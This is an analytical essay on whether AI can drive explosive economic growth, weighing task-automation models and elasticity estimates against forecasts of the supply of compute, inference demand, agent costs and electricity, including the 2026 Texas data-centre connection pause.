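In *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient, Economist correspondent Arjun Ramani and Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang combine the economic argument with technical and social obstacles. They imagine an economy that produces essays and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but does nothing for construction, the economy perhaps doubles in size. The constant-elasticity formula gives almost exactly that result for two equally weighted tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

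The technical obstacles that Ramani and Wang describe include robotics, which has progressed far more slowly than language models, and tacit knowledge, the things experts know but have never written down. Regulation is one of the social obstacles. Housing, energy, transport and healthcare make up more than a third of American GDP, and all of them involve complex physical work and are heavily regulated. Ramani and Wang also argue that much of what people buy is valuable because another person provides it, so people will pay a growing premium for human work as machine output becomes abundant.

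Since any essential task can hold back the whole, they want the obstacles judged together and warn that overcoming only some may not be enough. This is right if the task is essential and nothing can replace it, but not all their examples qualify. London Underground drivers earn close to twice the national median, although technology that could at least partly replace them has existed for decades. Their pay makes the trains more expensive to run but doesn't stop the service.

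Some of the technical section, from about mid-2023, is outdated. Ramani and Wang cited an analysis that called another tenfold increase in computing power impractical, and they took OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5 for some time as a possible sign that scale was no longer enough. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and several successors. The economic argument doesn't depend on those predictions, and Ramani and Wang don't claim to rule out explosive growth.

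### When the limit weakens

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use the same production function but reach a very different conclusion. They think that if AI can do nearly every task, there is about an even chance that world output will grow by 30% or more in at least one year this century.

One reason is that production can reorganise around the scarce input. In the two-task example, everybody stayed in the same job. If workers can instead move from the fast task to the slow one, the tenfold improvement raises output 2.3-fold rather than 1.8-fold, and the maximum gain rises from twofold to fourfold. More generally, if people keep a fraction f of the tasks and machines do the rest in unlimited amounts, output is multiplied by (1/f)^(E/(1 − E)) when nobody moves and by (1/f)^(1/(1 − E)) when all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. With 10% of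 tasks left and an elasticity E of 0.5, output grows tenfold if nobody moves and a hundredfold if they all do.

Erdil and Besiroglu use the hundredfold figure. That figure holds only if a former accountant is immediately as good at nursing or wiring a house as the people who already do it. The lower figure is probably more accurate over a few years, but over several decades people can train for other work.

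The last tasks also matter far more than the early ones. At an elasticity of 0.5, output doubles every time the remaining share of tasks halves, even if no workers switch tasks. Going from 90% automation to 95% therefore raises output by the same factor as going from zero to 50%. Growth is steady if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, as in the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, but slow at first and extremely fast at the end if they take over the same number each year. A long period of modest growth is compatible with explosive growth later, but only if machines eventually take over the difficult tasks.

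Full automation would also let companies increase labour through investment. At present, when output rises, they can build more machines but not more people. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an AI equivalent of a worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices, if it needed as much computation as their central estimate for the human brain. In a simple model with no technological progress, growth then exceeds 30% a year if the economy saves about a fifth of its output. But if the brain does ten times as much computation, the same formula requires the economy to save everything it produces. The model also leaves out the cost of robots.

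One obstacle they consider is that people might insist on human providers for some tasks. If this applies to 5% to 10% of tasks and the elasticity is 0.7, output still rises more than a thousandfold. In their pessimistic case, with 25% of tasks and an elasticity of a third, output rises eightfold. Both results assume that everybody moves into the jobs that still need humans. If nobody does, output in the pessimistic case rises only twofold.

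They are not much worried about land and energy, since people have built on only about 1.5% of habitable land and use a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But room to grow does not determine how fast output can grow. For output to rise by 30% a year for long, the stock of buildings and machines has to grow at a similar pace. Their best precedent is China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% at its peak. They expect AI to help close the gap to 30%, which is possible, but no country has sustained a rate close to that.

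The calculation is sensitive to f, and Erdil and Besiroglu concede that nobody has good information about it. They also acknowledge that unlimited machine output is a simplification. If AI adds only nine times the existing input on each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

### What is the true elasticity?

Most available estimates measure how easily capital replaces labour, and nearly all are below 1. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States. Jones and Tonetti cite a proposed mean of 0.3 from a review of many studies, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7.

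The production functions above require the elasticity between tasks, which is different from the elasticity between capital and labour. When capital becomes cheaper, firms use more of it in tasks that machines already do, and they also automate new tasks. Jones and Tonetti argue that this new automation makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are, so they treat the published estimates as upper bounds and choose 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu use the estimates without adjusting them. The argument for an upper bound is sound within the task model, but it doesn't show how far the true value lies below the published figures.

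The next table shows the factor by which output rises for elasticities within the disputed range, calculated with the two formulas for unlimited machine output.

| Elasticity | A third of tasks automated, nobody moves | A third automated, everybody moves | 90% automated, nobody moves | 90% automated, everybody moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 10 | 100 |
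| 0.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 215 | 2,150 |

The choice of elasticity changes the gain by a factor of about two when AI does a third of tasks, and by a factor of about 80 when it does 90%. Two economists who both believe in weak links can therefore still disagree enormously about the long run.

The share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, according to Jones and Tonetti, although computing power grew enormously. We would expect this decline if the elasticity is below 1, because an input's share of income then falls as the input becomes more plentiful. The decline isn't enough to calculate the exact elasticity, because the share also depends on how many new tasks people hand over to computers.

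All these estimates come from past changes in prices and technology, which were small compared with the change unlimited machine labour would bring. The formula assumes the elasticity stays the same however far one input outgrows the others, and that assumption has not yet been tested in any economy.

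## Can the supply of computing power keep up with the curve?

The supply of computing power for training can probably keep up until about 2028. Continuing at today's pace after that would take more money than companies can spend, unless the economy starts growing much faster. Supply for running models is already tight, especially for agents that work on long tasks, although better chips and software let the same data centres do more each year.

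A shortage of training compute would flatten the capability curve. A shortage of inference compute would not, but fewer people could afford the best models, or people would use them for less of their work.

### What happens to the curve if compute grows more slowly?

METR's time horizon and the compute OpenAI used for research and training both grew at steady exponential rates between 2019 and 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how the time horizon depends on compute.

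In the model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(AC)

Algorithms that are twice as good are therefore worth as much as twice the compute. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which take compute of their own (E):

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

The left side is the speed of improvement. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas are to find as the algorithms improve. Charles Jones introduced this kind of equation in 1995 to describe research in the economy as a whole.

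If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of algorithms settles at λ/β times that rate, and most of the adjustment takes only months. Suppose companies also keep splitting their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. Then

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute, with the algorithms unchanged. Since the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. (Halving an exponential rate means, for example, that compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling.)

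The model's equation for algorithms doesn't include researchers, so more or better researchers, human or AI, cannot speed up progress unless they get more compute for experiments. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on the same hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that their forecast stops applying if such an acceleration begins. They also added human researchers to the equation, using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff has grown 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then reduced the growth of the horizon by about 45%. But the number of human researchers grows slowly, so this variant has little bearing on what would happen if AI systems did the research.

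If models now have a 16-hour horizon and horizons double every four months, they will reach a working month of 167 hours in 13.5 months. If the growth of compute halves today, each doubling will take eight months and reaching a working month will take 27 months. The table also includes a working week, a working year, and a slowdown that starts a year from now.

| Goal | Trend continues | Compute growth halves now | Compute growth halves in a year |
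|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 5 months | 11 months | 5 months |
| 167 hours | 13.5 months | 27 months | 15 months |
| 2,000 hours | 28 months | 56 months | 44 months |

A slowdown that starts in a year hardly delays the working-month milestone, because most of the doublings needed to reach it happen before the slowdown begins. The same slowdown delays the working-year milestone by about 16 months.

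Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast of a slowdown on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. On that path, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon is much shorter today and more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown begins.

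These dates assume the old doubling time of about seven months. If horizons instead double every four months, a 16-hour horizon in spring 2026 would grow to one month by mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. Even the 80% horizon, which was about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, would reach a month in early 2028. In that case, the slowdown would mainly delay tasks that take people many months or years.

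### How well does the model hold up?

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. The models in each family differ in size but share training algorithms, so differences between them mostly come from compute. If γ is constant, plotting the horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales gives straight lines with the same slope.

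The plots came close to that. Whitfill and colleagues gave each pairing of model family and benchmark its own starting level, then fitted one slope to all 30 data points. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (a "shared-slope R²" of 0.906). The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained its large and small Llama models on the same amount of text, which uses compute inefficiently in the large ones. Correcting for this raised the figure to 0.949.

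The 30 data points are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only two model families. Whitfill and colleagues inferred Qwen's horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's less carefully than METR usually does. They call the result consistent with their theory but not decisive. It also bears only on the link between training compute and the horizon, and cannot show that compute limits progress in algorithms, which is the more doubtful assumption.

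If the flattening is real, a slowdown would cause a longer delay. In a version where γ falls as compute grows, the one-week horizon at 50% success arrives seven years late instead of two.

METR's newer data fit the theory less well. The horizon has grown about 1.6 times as fast since 2023 as in the original seven-month trend, and 2.4 times as fast since 2024. Under the theory, compute growth should have sped up in proportion. But according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025. That is only slightly faster than its average growth since 2018. Something besides the quantity of compute must have helped, and reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate. Reinforcement learning may have given a one-off boost, after which the old relationship returns, or it may have permanently raised the gain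 from each extra unit of compute. In both cases less compute would still mean slower progress, but I would not expect progress to slow in exact proportion.

### Could training runs keep growing until 2030?

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined the physical limits by estimating the largest single training run that each potential bottleneck would allow by 2030. It measured training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

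| Bottleneck | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Unavoidable delays within a run | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. That would continue the trend of roughly fourfold annual growth in training compute. It expected electricity to run short first, then chips. The limits on chip production at the time were advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit, and the manufacture of high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips need.

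A second report, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, came to a similar conclusion. It expects training compute to keep growing four- to fivefold a year, so that the largest models of 2030 use 1,000 times as much as those of 2025. The report starts by assuming that the trend will continue, and finds no compelling reason for it to break before 2030. It lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown.

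The largest training runs cannot indefinitely grow faster than the supply of computing power. The report itself projects that the world's total stock of AI computing power will grow 2.3-fold a year. Training runs can outpace that for a while because a single run used only about 2.5% of the total. But if the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, their share will nearly double annually and reach 40% after about four years. In the early 2030s, one run would need every AI chip in the world.

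These reports are compatible with Whitfill and colleagues' forecast because Epoch AI asked what developers could build if they were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, and left open whether they would. Whitfill and colleagues used what one developer expected to spend. Whether growth in training compute slows before 2030 therefore depends largely on how much developers spend.

### What do chip sales and spending show so far?

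By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, the 2022 chip usually used as the unit. According to October 2026 data in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Much of the difference comes from the 2023 surge in sales, which the newer figure leaves out.

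Growth of 2.5-fold a year is enough for the 2024 forecast. If it continues, the world will have about 870 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029. Epoch AI assumed in its central estimate for chips that a developer could put 100 million of them into one training run. That is about 12% of the projected stock, which is within the 10% to 40% of supply that Epoch AI assumed one company could assemble.

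The training runs themselves are harder to check. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it lists, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Getting from there to 2 × 10^29 FLOP in five years would take growth of about 3.3-fold a year, well below the past rate. But companies now disclose very little, and data on their training runs are sparse after early 2025, so outsiders would probably notice a slowdown only after a long delay.

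The leading developers are still expanding faster than the industry as a whole. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

The leading developers can expand their compute faster than world supply grows only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Anthropic and OpenAI probably used 15% to 20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while world supply triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. If world supply grows only about 2.6-fold a year, as recent data suggest, they reach 80% a year or so earlier. After that, the leading developers' compute can grow only about as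 fast as chip production.

Chip production, in turn, can only grow as fast as buyers are willing to pay for it. Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and already took up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. Chips deliver about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so buying 2.5 times as much computing power as the year before takes 1.9 times as much money. At that rate, annual investment would have to rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $3.7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks the growth leading developers are used to will become unsustainable unless AI makes the economy grow dramatically faster.

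Progress would slow but continue if investment stayed flat from 2027 while chips kept improving. The world's stock of computing power would grow about 1.8-fold in 2028 and 1.6-fold in 2029, compared with 2.6-fold in 2027. The 2029 growth is roughly half the earlier exponential rate. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power, and the leading developers can no longer increase their share of that power, a horizon that had doubled every four months would double every eight.

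Lenders do not appear to be holding back construction yet. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since lent nearly that much. One company borrowed $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years, and others borrowed about $15 billion to build data centres.

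Suppliers made most of this possible. Broadcom, which helps produce the chips, guarantees much of the chip debt, and Google backs rent payments on the data centres. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed part of the chip loan. They also took some direct risk on Anthropic by lending $4.5 billion without a guarantee, but they wanted 8.5% on that part, which is repaid last. The case is good evidence about 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was rising extraordinarily fast, but weaker evidence about a year in which revenue disappoints, because the suppliers that guarantee the loans would probably lose sales at the same time.

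### Is there enough compute to run the models?

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens the world could produce if all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

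A model processes a request in two stages. It first reads all the input at once, which takes mostly arithmetic. It then writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters (500 gigabytes in Kimi's case) and the stored record of the text so far from memory. Memory speed therefore usually matters more than processor speed while the model is writing.

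Providers serve many users at once so that they can share each fetch of the parameters. But each user's text needs its own stored record, and long texts also take much more arithmetic. In the simplified calculation, a rack of 72 chips reaches its maximum output with about 870 simultaneous users if each request contains 8,000 tokens, but with only about 130 if each contains 25,000. The estimates below include a correction, based on 111 measured runs, that reduced the theoretical output for short requests by almost half.

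Epoch AI estimated demand by starting with software engineers at companies that use AI heavily. Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers to use up to $300 worth of tokens a day, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If the roughly 14 million software engineers worldwide who use AI daily used it as heavily, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. By two broader counts, one for Google and one for all providers, token use has been growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing 3.4-fold.

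The next table combines these figures to show how long supply would last at those growth rates.

| Input per request | Possible output per second | Supply runs short, low demand | Supply runs short, high demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | after 4.3 years | after 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | after 3.2 years | after 5 months |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | after 10 months | already short |

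Whether the supply of computing power can keep up depends mainly on how people use the models. The same chips produce 40 times as much output for short requests as for the longest ones. Agents keep a long record of their work, which makes their requests long, so demand for compute can rise steeply as people move from chatbots to agents, even if the number of users stays the same.

The high-demand case is a poor guide to what people will buy. If 14 million engineers used $300 worth of tokens every working day, the bill would be about $1 trillion a year, many times the current revenue of all AI developers. Many of the engineers work for employers that could not pay this. Another weakness is that the token counts mix small, cheap models with large ones. The supply figures cover less than half of the world's computing power and assume that no chips are used for training or research.

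Market behaviour is better evidence of a shortage. Anthropic has lowered its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to use its models at other times. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, although chips normally get cheaper as they age. Anthropic also agreed to pay xAI, a direct competitor, up to $15 billion a year to rent one entire data centre and part of another. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet full demand, despite record investment. In November, Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described demand as exceeding supply.

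Demand from the heaviest users has meanwhile grown rapidly. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. These researchers are unusual because their employer owns the models and doesn't pay list prices, but their use may be an early sign of what other companies will want.

Supply is also growing faster than the May estimate suggested. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The new measure accounts for memory and the links between chips, which matter most for long tasks. The total computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters. Demand is growing tenfold a year, so a supply that grows 4.6-fold still falls behind by a factor of about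 2.2 each year, compared with 2.9 in the earlier calculation. High-bandwidth memory is especially important to watch because a shortage would reduce chip production overall, and chips with too little of it perform worst on the long tasks for which demand is rising fastest.

### Do longer tasks cost more than they are worth?

Even with enough chips, an AI system might be too expensive to use. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, points out that METR's graph shows the length of the tasks a model can do but not what the model costs to run on them. If the cost rises faster than the task length, a model could reach a one-month horizon and still be more expensive than the person it is supposed to replace.

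The relevant number is the cost of the AI's work divided by the cost of a human doing the same task. Suppose that whenever the horizon doubles, the AI's cost for a task at the horizon triples. The human cost only doubles, so the ratio rises by half each time. Over the 3.4 doublings from 16 to 167 hours, or about a month of work, the ratio would roughly quadruple. An agent that costs a tenth as much as a person at 16 hours would then cost 40% as much at 167 hours, and would lose its cost advantage after another two or three doublings.

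Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially at the frontier. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found instead that the cost ratio at each new model's 50% horizon has not increased, and that among the tasks models complete, long ones don't have higher ratios than short ones. Even when it limited spending to 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon still doubled about every three months. For a 16-hour task and an engineer who costs $100 an hour, that limit is $50.

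Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a rising cost. Longer tasks take more compute, just as they take people more hours. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* reserves the term "inference scaling" for improvements that come from spending more relative to what a human would cost for the same task. This is the right comparison for a forecast about jobs, because employers care whether an agent is cheaper than an employee.

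On that comparison, Redwood Research has the stronger case, at least for tasks like METR's. The result with a spending limit would be hard to explain if higher spending per task were the main cause of longer horizons. But the comparison uses a 50% success rate, so an employer also pays for failed attempts and for checking, and these can easily cost more than the $50.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* offers another response to Ord, who argues that the shift towards inference will be a lasting economic burden. The company that trains a model can spread the cost of training over all its users, whereas somebody has to pay for inference on every use. The paper agrees that using more inference compute is often an efficient way to solve a task that a model can barely do, but argues that the burden may not last because the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls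 quickly. It adds that there is little data on how well reinforcement learning scales, and that developers have probably made it much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the lowest rate, most cost problems are temporary. A capability that costs 10 times as much as human labour when it first appears would reach the human cost after about 13 months, and one that costs 100 times as much would take about 25 months. However, the range is very wide and describes past benchmarks. Nobody knows whether the cost of month-long tasks will fall as quickly.

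### How far can efficiency stretch the same chips?

Some of the gains come from better ways of running the same model. Providers can process one customer's input while the memory is busy with another customer's output. They can also let a small model guess the next few tokens and have the large model check them all at once, which multiplies total output by 1.6 to 2. The May estimate of supply already included both techniques, so their gains should not be added to it again.

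The larger gains come from smaller models that match older large ones. Kimi K2.6 scores 152 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newer model in May 2026, scored eight points higher, but its output tokens cost 7.5 times as much as Kimi K2.6's that month. Customers who need only the previous year's performance can switch to a model like Kimi K2.6 and free the expensive chips for others.

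Epoch AI therefore expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models without making AI worse for ordinary users, who would use smaller models that keep improving. Companies would pay high prices for the best models in work such as programming. This is plausible, but lower costs also create demand. Axios noted that the cost of compute is falling sharply while usage rises even faster, so total spending keeps climbing. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

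A forecaster who wants to know what most firms will use should therefore start from what a cheap model can do, rather than the best one. At 14 points a year on the index, Kimi's eight-point gap to GPT-5.5 is about seven months of progress. If horizons double every four months, a model that far behind has a horizon a little under a third as long.

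## Is electricity a limit, or a cost and a delay?

Electricity is mostly a cost and a delay for a single company. A developer with enough money can usually power a new data centre within a few years, and sometimes much sooner by generating electricity on site. Electricity is closer to a limit for the industry as a whole, because turbine and transformer factories expand more slowly than orders for chips. If chip sales kept growing at their recent pace until 2030, AI would need far more electricity than the main forecasts predict.

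### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity. Engineers measure it in gigawatts (GW) for the largest sites. Energy is the total electricity a site uses over a period, and forecasters give it in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. A data centre that draws 1 GW continuously uses 8.76 TWh in a year.

A country can have enough energy while one of its regions is short of power. Power stations have to meet demand at every moment, and the lines that carry electricity to a site have limited capacity. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) reports that 42% of the capacity on the main Texas grid sat idle half the time in 2024. That spare capacity doesn't help on the hottest afternoon of the year, when air conditioning pushes up demand, or at a site whose local line is already full.

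### How much electricity do data centres use?

Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*. The agency's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts the figure for 2025 at 485 TWh, 17% higher, with use by AI-focused data centres up 50%.

The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Their average draw would rise from about 55 GW to 108 GW, and AI-focused data centres would use three times as much energy as in 2025. This estimate combines two opposing trends. The electricity needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but people increasingly use AI for video, reasoning and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity per request as a short text answer.

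In 2025 the IEA also published three alternatives to its Base Case, with results for 2035.

| Case | Main assumptions | Use in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI, sturdier supply chains, more freedom over where data centres go and how they get power | over 1,700 TWh |
| Base | Current industry plans, limited by expected supply | about 1,200 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI as in the Base Case, faster efficiency gains | about 970 TWh |
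| Headwinds | Slower adoption, local bottlenecks, tight supply chains | about 700 TWh |

The highest figure is about 2.4 times the lowest, and much of that range comes from factors other than electricity supply. In the Headwinds case, use stays low mainly because people adopt AI more slowly, and in the High Efficiency case they get the same services from less electricity. Low electricity use in the 2030s would therefore be poor evidence that electricity had held AI back.

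In its update, the IEA hardly changed its earlier central projection of 945 TWh for 2030, but it concluded that bottlenecks had made the fastest near-term growth less likely. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article by an adviser to the 2025 report, describes a cut to the early years of the Lift-Off case as the only significant revision. The IEA thinks electricity use after 2030 could exceed its earlier projections if investment relieves the bottlenecks.

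### The power needs of a single training run

The largest training runs are a harder problem for the grid than AI's total worldwide demand because they concentrate so much of it. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, forecasts that the largest runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW.

They start from the growth in training compute, which is four- to fivefold a year, and divide it by two things that reduce the power a run needs. Leading AI chips do about 40% more computing per unit of energy each year, and longer runs spread the same work over more days. Epoch AI expects the length of runs to grow by 10% to 20% a year. With middle values, the calculation is

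4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15) ≈ 2.8

so the power for the largest run grows about 2.8-fold a year. The historical rate is 2.2-fold. The largest runs in 2025 drew just over 100 megawatts (0.1 GW), which would grow to about 5 GW in five years at the historical rate. This is a forecast of what developers will want. Epoch AI and EPRI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply it, and they are least confident about the upper end.

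A 100-day training run at 4 to 16 GW would use 10 to 38 TWh, only 1% to 4% of the energy that the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. But 16 GW is more than a sixth of the highest demand Texas has recorded. Developers can avoid needing so much power in one place by splitting a run across several sites, as Google DeepMind has done.

### From an empty site to a running data centre

A developer needs land and permits, including an air permit if it plans to burn gas on site. It also applies to the grid operator for a connection. The operator simulates the grid at peak demand to see whether the new site would overload any part of it, then tells the developer what the necessary upgrades would cost. If the developer accepts, they sign an agreement and the utility builds the upgrades. Meanwhile the developer orders transformers, which reduce the voltage of transmission lines to the level its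 equipment uses, and possibly gas turbines.

The table gives recent estimates of the waits, taken from the sources above and from NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* and Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025).

| Step | Wait |
|---|---|
| From connection request to signed agreement | 34 months (median for power plants, 2023) |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years (*The IEA Weighs in*) or 4 to 5 years (NYU DRI) |
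| Large gas turbines | 3 to 4 years (Epoch AI, 2025) or 5 years (*The IEA Weighs in*, 2026) |
| Smaller gas turbines | 18 to 24 months |
| The data centre itself | 2 to 3 years |

The connection figure is only a rough guide, because data centres and power plants wait in separate queues. The two transformer estimates may refer to different sizes, and using one instead of the other could change a forecast by two years.

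Developers can do most of these steps at the same time, so the slowest one determines when the data centre opens. If the turbines take five years, paying extra to get transformers in two years instead of three won't make it open any sooner.

Nearly half of the 12 GW of American data centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation, according to NYU DRI, which blames a shortage of electrical equipment. Some of those projects would probably have failed anyway, because developers announce more than they build. The IEA, which tracks construction by satellite, finds that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months. The shortages have delayed many projects, but overall capacity has still grown rapidly.

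### The 2026 pause in Texas

Texas is the fastest-growing data centre market in the United States. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that supplies about 90% of the state's electricity. By August 2026, ERCOT had requests to connect more than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centres, with a combined demand of 474 GW. The state's record demand, set on 22 July, was 91 GW (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*).

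On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue and told regulators not to let any more connect until the audit was complete. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026), he wanted to know each project's owners, financing, water use, expected power use and plans for on-site generation. ERCOT responded the same day by postponing "Batch Zero", its first joint study of how much power large new users could have, and by no longer letting data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more switch on.

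The order left two ways around the pause. About 50 Texas counties lie outside ERCOT's region, and lawyers thought sites running entirely on their own generators were probably exempt too (National Law Review, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification*, 2026). But on 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres. Gas turbines need air permits, so new projects could no longer count on generating their own power either.

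That second pause lasted eight weeks. The regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November, and FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX soon received one for a $24 billion data centre. The article describes ERCOT's audit as complete, but ERCOT had only finished collecting information. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports no sign as of 28 November that the grid pause had ended.

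On 3 December, four months into the pause, ERCOT still planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present the findings a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The restrictions may continue after that. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January, has promised a moratorium on data centres until lawmakers agree on stricter rules. New York began its own year-long halt in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*.

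The 474 GW greatly overstates what companies will build. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it put 66 GW in its top tier and 128 GW in a second tier, and excluded 302 GW from Batch Zero. Developers can afford to hold places they may never use. Batch Zero required a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections And The ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026). That is $50 million for a 1 GW site, which might cost $30 billion to build. Still, the top tier alone equals almost three quarters of Texas's record demand, so the grid would struggle even without the speculative requests.

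### Can companies pay their way around the problem?

Epoch AI argues that data centre developers can afford to pay more for electricity, because the chips in a leading data centre cost about ten times as much as the power. If the price of electricity tripled, the combined cost of chips and power would rise by only 18%. *The IEA Weighs in* relays a broader IEA estimate that energy will account for about 20% of investment related to data centres until 2030. Even on that estimate, the cost of electricity is unlikely to determine whether a profitable data centre gets built.

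Waiting for electricity can cost a company more than paying a high price for it. Each year, new chips deliver about 30% more computing power per dollar, so a chip that sits unused for a year loses roughly 23% of its value. Paying triple for electricity over the chip's working life would cost an extra 20% of the chip's price. A company whose chips are ready is better off paying the higher price if it gets power a year sooner, even before counting the revenue lost by waiting.

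This helps to explain why xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines at its Memphis data centre in 2024. The company could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when the data centre opened, so it generated power on site. It later planned to keep the turbines for emergencies.

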